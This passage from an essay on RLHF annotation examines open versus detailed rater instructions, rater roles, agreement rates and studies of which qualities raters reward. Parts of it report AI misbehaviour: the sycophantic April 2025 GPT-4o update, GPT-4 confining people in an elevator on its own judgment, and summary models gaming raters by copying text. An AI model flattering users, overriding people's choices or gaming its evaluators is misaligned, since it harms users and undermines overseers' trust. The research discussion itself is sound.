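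Some of those readings are strange. In one conversation, a user says that having rich and poor people is just how America works. One of the two replies asks whether a hierarchy of social classes is natural or inevitable. GPT-4o judged this reply better at avoiding professional advice, although neither reply gives any.

AI graders also disagree about what principles mean. In a study by He and colleagues, five open-weight models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about recognizing equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. That rule has nearly the same wording as one of the 21 principles in the Buyl study.

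Unanimity among five graders is a demanding standard. If each departed from the common view only 13% of the time, they would fail to agree unanimously in half of all cases. GPT-4o was also not one of the five. Still, a different oracle could plausibly have produced different consensuses.

Estimates of how much of Anthropic's data is harmful vary even more. Chehbouni and colleagues classified 43.7% of the supposedly harmless choices as harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check a somewhat different selection of pairs and found 6.6% of the preferred answers unsafe. The samples and definitions differ, but such a large gap makes it hard to treat any one interpretation of "harmful" as neutral.

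A second problem is that the 21 principles were not the raters' instructions. Anthropic's raters had to consider only which answer was more harmful, and PKU's raters had to judge helpfulness only by quality, clarity and relevance. One principle is also enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither answer, and each principle favored neither in more than half of the comparisons. Suppose only "be helpful" favors an answer, and one of Anthropic's raters rejects that answer as slightly more harmful. The study counts that choice as arbitrary, even though the rater followed the instructions exactly.

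None of the 21 statements mentions privacy or brevity. Suppose a rater rejects the more complete of two answers because it includes a stranger's home address. If GPT-4o doesn't treat the address as a harm, helpfulness alone favors the complete answer. The rater's choice then counts as arbitrary, even though defenders of open instructions want raters to make this kind of choice. The measure can't distinguish a choice based on an unlisted attribute from a whim, because both depart from the list.

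Some departures are surely mistakes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* cites an example from PKU's data where a user asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas. The answer marked as safer suggests putting the plate in the trunk, while the rejected one doesn't help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in Anthropic's data that conflicted with the predictions of a model trained on that data. A language model trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. But this method would also reverse the choices of a few raters who had noticed something that most others missed.

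The reward models in the Buyl study offer a clue about how much of the raters' arbitrariness is error. Reward models can't learn to predict random mistakes, so if the raters' arbitrary choices were only that, a good reward model should seldom repeat them. On Anthropic's data, the reward models went against the consensus about 22% of the time, not far below the raters' 29%. Part of that 22% must be the models' own error, since they predicted only 75% of raters' choices correctly. The rest would have to come from a pattern in the raters' choices, which could be an attribute worth rewarding, a shared bias or the instruction to judge harm alone.

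Buyl and colleagues also treat everyone who rated a dataset as a single human annotator, so their figures can't show whether a few eccentric raters made most of the arbitrary choices or nearly everyone made some. That makes the figures weaker evidence for their warning about "idiosyncratic biases."

The remaining complaint, that raters don't give reasons, doesn't depend on GPT-4o. A judge who departs from the plain reading of a law has to explain why, and others can then assess the explanation. If the privacy-minded rater had left a note, the researchers could have added privacy to their list. Without one, the data don't show whether the choice was insightful or capricious.

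### Can anyone remove discretion?

Even a perfect list of principles would need someone to apply it. Buyl and colleagues accept this, and quote Barak's remark that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion." Their three cases help explain why some discretion remains. Adding principles leaves fewer comparisons that no principle can settle, but it probably creates new conflicts between principles. Making principles narrower avoids some of those conflicts, but leaves more comparisons that no principle covers.

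Razeghi reaches the same conclusion through hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. On this view, which draws on Hans-Georg Gadamer, people work out what a principle demands by considering a particular case, and can't fix its meaning beforehand and then apply it mechanically. Two people can accept the same principle and reasonably disagree about its scope or weight, so a longer list of principles won't settle the disagreement. If raters don't make the judgment, it enters elsewhere, such as in a tie-breaking rule or the method for combining votes.

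Discretion can also pass to the model. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator, along with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety, then released them later because further confinement might do more harm than good. The laws had not determined what GPT-4 should do, and no human rater was involved.

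This reply answers any demand to eliminate discretion, but it doesn't justify giving raters a single sentence of instructions. Judges also interpret, but they have statutes, precedents and appeals. He and colleagues grant that a broad standard can adapt to unforeseen circumstances better than a rigid rule. But they argue that its value depends on institutions that catch misreadings, and AI training has few of these.

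The two sides may be closer than they appear. Razeghi wants interpretation to be traceable, consistent and open to criticism. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record discretionary decisions and the reasons for them, and want people to be able to review and correct the results. Both proposals let raters keep using their judgment, while detailed rubrics limit it by deciding some questions in advance.

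Asking for reasons could, however, reduce the coverage that open instructions are meant to provide. A rater who must justify every choice may start to prefer answers that are easy to defend, for example by choosing a condolence letter with more facts over one that sounds warmer. Reviewers could reduce this risk by accepting "I can't say why" as a reason and checking whether other raters make the same choice between the same two answers.

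## The view that it depends on the raters' role

Whether a rater who departs from a principle has made a mistake depends on the rater's job. A company that wants raters to apply its policy has good reason to correct the rating, but a researcher studying public opinion would falsify the data by correcting it. Some researchers therefore think that whether open instructions are appropriate depends on what the ratings are for, which designers have to decide first.

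### Recording many views or applying one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to collect judgments on subjective matters such as hate speech. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view that the designers have written down. A researcher who wants to know how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive data. An engineer building a filter for a social media company needs prescriptive data, because the filter has to enforce the company's policy whatever the raters think of it.

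If two raters disagree in a prescriptive project, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. The designers should correct the rating or rewrite the guideline, and they can use kappa as a rough measure of quality. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be the finding. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries where views varied widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A single majority label for each item would hide that contrast. Some disagreement in a descriptive project is still error, but designers have no official answer to check it against.

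Both approaches take a lot of resources. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, and even those can't settle every case, though written guidelines at least let outsiders see the chosen view and challenge it. A descriptive project needs dozens or hundreds of raters per item to represent a population. One study recruited 641 people for only 15 examples. For InstructGPT, by contrast, a single contractor labeled most comparisons to save money, so the data rarely show whether people would have disagreed about a given pair.

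Röttger and colleagues do not consider either approach superior, but they warn against failing to choose one. Raters given little guidance tend to apply their own views, as the team's small experiment also suggested. The resulting labels neither reflect a consistent policy nor work as a usable survey of raters' views.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the last word is German for "an end in itself"). They argue that legitimate differences between raters are worth preserving for their own sake, even when this doesn't improve a model. They want designers to choose raters as pollsters choose respondents, and to publish each person's ratings. On this view, a company that collapses raters' disagreement into a single answer loses something valuable, even if it openly wants only its own policy applied. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest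 following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and record the dissents.

### Which qualities, and whose definitions

Kirk and colleagues extend this scheme to chat models by adding a second choice. Besides deciding who defines a quality, designers decide whether to ask about answers in general (a broad dimension) or about named qualities (specific dimensions). The two choices give four combinations:

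- **Broad and prescriptive:** An OpenAI summarization project asked raters which summary was best, but explained in detail what makes a summary good.
- **Broad and descriptive:** Chatbot Arena, a public website, asks visitors which of two models' answers is better and doesn't define "better."
- **Specific and prescriptive:** Google's chatbot LaMDA had raters judge named qualities, including safety, which the guidelines defined according to the company's AI principles.
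- **Specific and descriptive:** Anthropic's assistant project named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let raters interpret them.

In this scheme, "open instructions" can mean that the question is broad or that raters are free to interpret it. OpenAI's summary raters answered an open question but had little freedom to decide what it meant. Anthropic's raters answered a narrower question but could count a leaked address as a harm, even though nobody had listed privacy.

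Real projects don't fit these categories perfectly. LaMDA's raters also had to use common sense, and some words need less definition than others. Kirk and colleagues mention a Polish dictionary from 1745 that defined a horse by saying everyone can see what it is. That kind of definition may be good enough for the length of an answer, but it isn't for harmlessness.

### Three reasons to listen to a rater

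Kirk and colleagues ask designers whether they want to encode one belief or capture many. Coyne asks why designers should defer to raters at all and gives three possible answers.

Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A rater in this role should guess what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule any rating they dislike. The designers should hire people who already make choices similar to theirs, ask them which answer best fits company policy, and check the ratings against their own. When raters disagree, the designers can treat the minority as mistaken.

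Alternatively, raters may supply evidence that the designers lack. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, designers should ask people with relevant knowledge what they know. Agreement between raters is then a reasonable check, and a majority vote may be enough. Varied raters also help, because people can often foresee harms to their own group that outsiders miss. If the evidence concerns public opinion, such as whether a song lyric is offensive, designers need a cross-section of the public. They shouldn't expect agreement, and they should keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer, not just the most common answer.

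In the third role, raters have authority. They act as a small legislature, and their choice gives designers a reason to comply even if the designers think it is wrong. Designers should select these raters randomly and representatively, tell them how their votes will affect the system, and not remove them for disagreeing. How to combine the votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but a minority group's votes may deserve extra weight.

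### One instruction, four designs

Suppose a user asks for a five-day fasting plan. One answer gives one with safety warnings, and the other declines and recommends seeing a doctor. A rater told to "choose the more harmless answer" could be in any of these roles. The table applies Coyne's advice to this case, with evidence split into its two kinds.

| What the ratings are for | Who should rate | A clearer question | How to check the ratings | If 60 of 100 raters favor declining |
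|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People trained on the company's past decisions | Which answer best fits our policy on health advice? | Compare them with the designers' choices | Declining wins unless the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Doctors and others who know the risks of fasting | Given what you know, which answer is less likely to cause injury? | Measure agreement between raters | Declining is probably safer |
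| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Which answer would most people consider less harmful? | Don't require agreement | Keep the 60–40 split |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative panel | Should the assistant be allowed to provide this plan? | Don't require agreement | Declining wins under majority rule, and the company complies |

How to train on the same 60 votes therefore depends on the raters' role. If the votes measure public opinion, the reward model should learn a gap of only about 0.4 points between the answers. If the votes decide the question, training can treat declining as the winning answer.

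For factual questions, the case for trusting a majority comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn that real judgments almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, though weaker versions of the theorem exist. For example, raters who have all read the same bad advice about fasting are not independent, and they are unlikely to be right.

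Coyne would choose the raters' role by asking whether a question has a correct answer. The chance of injury from a five-day fast is a factual question, but how much risk an assistant should help an adult take is not. Coyne leaves the choice to the designers or to raters with authority when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. The designers have a stronger claim on matters such as tone because the company owns the product, and their control also makes it clear who is responsible for harm. Coyne favors public authority for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election.

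### When nobody has chosen a role

Coyne's first failure mode, self-defeat, occurs when parts of a project work against each other. A team might recruit raters to learn about community standards, then dismiss those who disagree with the designers. Coyne sees a mild case in Anthropic's project, where researchers valued raters' independent judgment but discussed hard cases with them on Slack.

Thin instructions can be self-defeating when they lead raters to assume different roles, which Coyne calls fragmentation. In the fasting example, half the raters might choose the refusal because they expect the company to want it, and the other half might choose the plan because they would want it themselves. The reward model then learns from a 50–50 vote to score the answers as equally good, though there may be no rater who thinks they are.

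Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree, but nobody has shown how common fragmentation is. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

Coyne's example is the sentence telling OpenAI's raters to make sure outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. That sentence alone leaves the role unclear, but the full guidelines are more detailed. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their raters anonymously, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Fragmentation is still possible, since each rater could be confident about a different role. The guidelines encourage this by combining OpenAI's priorities with the rater's own preference in borderline cases.

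The third failure mode is misattribution, where a company publicly misdescribes how it collected its ratings. This can lead to what Coyne calls responsibility laundering. Suppose a company announces that a panel of the public decided what its model may say about fasting, but it chose panelists who agreed with its staff and overruled them when they disagreed. The panel seems to share the blame for a bad answer, although the company kept control. Kirk and colleagues see a related danger in open instructions, which can look like a grassroots approach while leaving a few unrepresentative people responsible for steering the model.

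Outsiders can rarely check such claims. Xu and colleagues, citing the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), report that developers of major models almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and also found its disclosures inadequate. They describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research, which elicits people's judgments, and content moderation, which determines what a system may produce.

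In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of raters, researchers and customers, and they did not claim that any of these groups was the right source. Coyne classifies the project as extension but quotes only the part about researchers, so the project was probably more mixed than that label implies.

### Combining the roles

Coyne thinks some mixtures of these roles can work. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a panel chosen for agreeing with the designers is not independent of them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want whatever the experts or the public think. Evidence and authority fit together most easily. The philosopher David Estlund, for example, compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because juries tend to get things right and because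 their members are chosen at random.

A project can also give different jobs to different people. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public chose the principles and a model applied them. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could identify the relevant considerations and experts could add any that the public missed.

A harder problem is that some raters may have no real opinion to contribute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that, in two datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing those raters may improve the data if their ratings are evidence, but it looks more like taking away their votes if they have authority.

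### Can paid raters represent the public?

A small pool hired for convenience doesn't meet Coyne's conditions for authority, because its members are not a random or representative sample and the company usually hasn't agreed to be bound by their decisions. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried something closer to a citizens' assembly in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 people by lottery from the raters in PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations and preferences. Quotas matched the panel to US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion.

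They gave each rater equal weight by averaging the training loss first for each rater and then across the panel, so someone with 1,000 comparisons counted no more than someone with ten. They then used 75 principles from a separate, representative US panel to compare the resulting models with others trained on the full pool. The models trained on the lottery panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the results.

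This supports the claim that who rates can affect how well a model reflects a public's stated principles, but it doesn't show that the panel had authority. The researchers picked its members from people who had already finished rating, so nobody had asked them to act as representatives. The researchers also matched the panel's quotas to the US population but did not limit it to people in the United States.

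Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that RLHF can't give morally controversial answers political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that RLHF is only a technique for putting norms into a model, whoever chooses them. A company could use it to apply the decisions of an elected body or of its own chief executive. On this view, using paid raters doesn't prevent a model's answers from being legitimate, but it isn't enough to make them legitimate.

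Steingrüber and Baum also question whether authority is the main issue. They think coercion is the more pressing worry, because an assistant that refuses to order meat restricts the user without claiming any right to command. Users who can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat themselves are not coerced. Several assistants with different values might therefore protect people better than a perfectly chosen panel. Democratic procedures also need their own justification, because people can reasonably reject the voting rules.

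### Does splitting the task bring back the list?

Coyne's main recommendation is to divide rating into separate dimensions and choose the raters' role in each. Doctors could judge medical accuracy, a public sample could judge offensiveness, and the company could decide on tone. Even helpfulness would need splitting, since it includes qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

But someone has to name the dimensions, and raters won't assess any attribute that is left out. Designers could keep one broad question to catch "unknown unknowns" and treat raters' answers to it as evidence of what the list missed, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give those answers.

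The same problem arises whenever dimensions conflict. Suppose declining to plan the fast scores two points higher on safety, and providing the plan scores three points higher on helpfulness. The plan wins if the two dimensions have equal weight, but declining wins if safety counts double. Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't settle the weights, but replies that any single reward contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should decide the weights, but someone must answer that question too, normally the designers in a company's own project.

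## Do raters reward qualities that no designer listed?

Designers can't list every quality in advance, so the results of training depend heavily on which unlisted qualities raters reward. Researchers can look for these in published datasets of raters' choices, provided they don't start from their own list, since a study that tests only for politeness and length will miss everything else.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoided this problem by first using software to find how paired answers differ, then checking which differences predict raters' choices. They focused on five datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), PRISM, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Reddit comments ranked by votes, and Community Alignment, a newer multilingual dataset.

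A dataset's measurable preferences are the features on which its paired answers differ, such as emoji use, whether or not anyone cares about them. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer raters chose.

### From pairs of answers to named features

The analysis converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to summarize the difference with 32 numbers, only about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair. With so few numbers available, each tends to capture one recurring contrast, such as an answer formatted as a list versus one written as a paragraph.

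Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgments track the feature's numerical values. No step so far uses raters' choices, so a team could check what its dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

The last step brings in the choices, using a separate formula for each feature:

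P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

Here α is a constant, β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, and γ adjusts for raters' preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues report the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs where A shows more of the feature and pairs where B does. A difference of −31 percentage points for refusals means that, at equal length, the refusing answer wins roughly 35% of the time and the other answer 65%.

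To see how much of raters' behavior the features capture, the researchers compared them with a full reward model trained on the same choices. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over chance. On Anthropic's data, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features achieved only 30% of the gain. The average across the five datasets was 67%.

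The features also resemble the reasons raters give. Some raters for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, but the software's input did not include these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The analysis largely leaves out correctness, an important quality. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to register whether an answer is right. Their results therefore don't show how much raters value correctness on such questions.

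### What raters rewarded

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text (Markdown formatting) | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over changes of mindset | +17 |
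| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |

Raters respond to qualities that nobody asked them about. LMArena doesn't define "better," so its visitors' preference for headings and lists is their own. The most welcome example comes from PRISM, whose raters often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion. They penalized answers that declined to take any view, but they also penalized answers that asserted definite opinions, by 8 points. They seem to want an assistant that engages with hard questions and stays balanced, which designers would struggle to write as a rule.

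Anthropic's data is weaker evidence for coverage. Its raters favored answers that deflected unethical requests, but harmlessness was one of the project's stated goals. They also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, which is often reasonable because a direct answer usually helps more. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn never to sound unsure, and they cite earlier research in which training on this data made models more overconfident.

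The preference against refusals on LMArena is more troubling. In the comparisons where this feature is strongest, one answer correctly refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and visitors overwhelmingly choose the one that complies. They may really want what they asked for, so whether this is a bias depends on whether the ratings should serve anyone besides the person making the request.

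The effect is large for a developer who wants a safe model. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model on the result. The new model's accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing. It did not do significantly worse on other tests.

Community Alignment's raters probably penalized sustainability because it was irrelevant to the request, not because they disliked it. Three quarters of them place themselves at the political center or left, and in the examples, the rejected answers gave environmental advice that users hadn't asked for. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and the answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another wanted to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Raters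 had good reason to reject both answers, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

All these figures are correlations. An answer with headings may also be better organized, and adjusting for length doesn't separate the effect of headings from that of organization. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to produce a feature whether or not that feature caused anyone's choice.

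The same feature can also help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lower them in Anthropic's data. Developers who mix datasets, as many do, may be training on contradictory signals.

### Raters can only reward what varies

The study's most important lesson is that PRISM and Community Alignment can measure quite different preferences because they generated their answers differently. Both gave raters the same instruction, which was to start conversations guided by their values.

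PRISM's answers came from 21 models working independently and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers at once, instructed to make them represent "diverse values." Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, or whether they offer optimism or social criticism. A rater with firm views about budget travel would have had few chances to express them in PRISM.

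A rater's choice between two answers can reveal a preference for an attribute only if the answers differ in that attribute. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment, measured how often this condition fails. They compare the problem to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, since neither choice would reveal that preference.

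Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favorite from four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. The contrasts included traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and security (which the researchers call survival values) versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

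The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preference scores. A set of four answers from one model included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values, without naming traditional or survival values, raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

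A training experiment shows that better raters would not have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and answers and replaced the raters with an AI grader that always favored one value, such as the more traditional answer. The fine-tuned models barely moved toward that value. When the researchers kept the grader but used a deliberately varied set of answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same grader also scored the fine-tuned models, so its mistakes could affect these figures, but it applied the same standard to both sets of answers.

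Whoever decides how to generate the answers also decides, perhaps without noticing, which attributes raters can reward. This weakens the claim that open instructions free the training data from designers' expectations. Asking for varied answers helps but has risks. It is probably why Community Alignment contains formal outfits chosen for environmental reasons, from which a reward model could learn a misleading penalty for sustainability.

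### Common preferences and rare ones

If 32 features explain most of what a reward model can predict, raters may care about fewer things than supporters of open instructions suppose. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with each visitor's choice, and asked it for the likely reasons. It produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which the researchers grouped into 230 categories. Just 21 of these categories cover more than 89% of the distinct preferences. The most common are clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

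The team also asked 50 people to select plausible reasons for the original visitors' choices in a set of comparisons. They selected "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences, but this is too strong, because the participants were explaining strangers' choices from a preset list. A visitor who had rejected an answer because it exposed an address might have given a reason that neither GPT-4o nor a later reader would guess.

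GPT-4o's instructions also specified "stylistic" reasons, which would tend to favor clarity over ethics. And the categories are so broad that "clarity" alone combines 474 of the original preferences, including situational awareness and visual or spatial imagery. A few categories this broad can cover many preferences even if people value many different things.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover more specific principles. Their method runs Constitutional AI in reverse, working back from raters' choices to written principles:

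1. A language model looks at individual comparisons and proposes principles that might explain each choice.
2. An algorithm groups similar proposals.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, voting for one answer, the other or neither.
5. The researchers drop principles whose votes don't help to predict the raters' choices, along with those relevant to less than 10% of the data, and keep the best of the rest.

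The result is a short constitution. The researchers test it by having a language model judge the comparisons by it and counting how often the model's judgments match the raters'.

The method can uncover arbitrary tastes. Given 30 invented comparisons, it often recovered something close to the three rules behind them: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In real data, it found more concerning patterns. A principle of choosing the overly long answer matched about 57% of the choices it applied to in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and a principle of favoring numbered lists matched 72% of the relevant choices in PRISM.

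Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that a good match doesn't show that raters had the principle in mind. The method can also miss common attributes. When Movva and colleagues ran it on LMArena, none of its ten leading principles captured visitors' dislike of refusals, even though 16% of the pairs differed in refusal.

Rare attributes are even less likely to appear. If privacy mattered in one comparison in a thousand, it would come up about 18 times in the Chatbot Arena sample. Vodrahalli and colleagues would have dropped it, because they kept only categories found in at least 1% of the data, or about 183 comparisons. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a 10% cutoff. Movva and colleagues set no such cutoff, but a list of 32 features is unlikely to include rare ones. None of the features they list for the five main datasets concerns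 privacy.

On the Community Alignment dataset, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, reliably described features from 24 to 72, so the answers differ in many more ways than the shorter list suggests. Across all the datasets, however, the larger sets didn't improve predictions of which answer raters would choose.

These studies show that a few common features explain most choices, but they can't show whether raters also respond to the rare attributes that worry supporters of open instructions. Predictive accuracy counts every comparison equally, so an attribute that matters in one comparison in a thousand can raise it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The coverage argument is about preventing harm, which can depend on such attributes. A better test would show raters many pairs that differ in one rare attribute, such as whether a response includes a stranger's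 home address, and count how often they notice.

### When raters' shortcuts reach the model

Raters can also reward a quality that nobody wants by judging from a sign that is quick to check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case from OpenAI's work on summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

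The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, so it partly gave raters what the instructions asked for. By the researchers' own count, 26 of the copying model's 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

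But raters also preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues saw this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what raters were evaluating. They suspected that some raters checked mainly for copied text because that let them work quickly. The team had trouble monitoring quality while ratings fed continuously into training, and did not catch the problem.

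Chatbots' overuse of certain words may be a more recent example. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, only one of which had been trained on human preferences, by having them continue about 9,850 medical abstracts. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often.

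The researchers then generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired versions that used many of the favored words with versions of similar length that used few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and asked only which version they "overall prefer." After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and very fast responses, participants preferred the version with more of the favored words in 52.4% of about 4,000 ratings.

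Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score advantage of about 0.1, the same as one privacy-minded rater in 20 would produce. If such a small preference is enough to make a model protect privacy, it may also be enough to make a model overuse the word "underscore."

The causal link is uncertain, though. The two versions of Llama also differ in other training, and the favored words may accompany other features of style. In pairs containing "nuanced", raters chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, but the preference could also come from the raters' age or dialect.

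The clearest recent case involves ChatGPT's users, who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and no definition of either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added these ratings as a reward signal. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' tendency to favor agreeable answers probably made the sycophancy worse.

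OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launching a new model. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But in the least structured check, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, then began withdrawing it three days later.

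## What low agreement between raters means

Raters with open instructions often disagree about which answer is better. Critics take this as evidence of arbitrary judgment, and defenders as evidence that people want different things. An agreement rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because careless raters, raters with firm but opposite opinions and raters with no opinion can all produce the same rate.

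### What the early figures measure

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers made the same choice as Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compared raters with each other. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these four rates correspond to kappas of 0.26, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.46.

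OpenAI's raters had longer guidelines than Anthropic's and agreed more often, but the guidelines may not be the reason. Anthropic's raters judged replies in their own conversations, while OpenAI's ranked several answers to somebody else's request. The raters differed too. OpenAI screened the people who produced its training data but not a separate group, and the unscreened group agreed more often. The summarization researchers, who presumably understood their own standard better than any contractor, still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

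Agreement also depends on which answers raters compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes one pair of summaries that split raters 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. A project that pairs strong answers with weak ones will therefore tend to report higher agreement than one that pairs answers of similar quality, even if the raters and instructions are the same.

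The number of options also affects how often raters agree. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 participants from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. The instructions were deliberately generic and didn't define "quality." Two raters made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with 63% in Anthropic's study. But these raters could also choose "no preference," so they would agree by chance only about 36% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, higher than Anthropic's 0.26. Dropping the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements raised agreement to 67% without any change in the raters' judgments.

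Isolating the effect of detailed instructions would take an experiment that changes the instructions and nothing else.

### Two explanations for 63%

Suppose all raters share one standard, but each applies it correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right (0.75² = 0.5625) or both are wrong (0.25² = 0.0625), so they agree 62.5% of the time.

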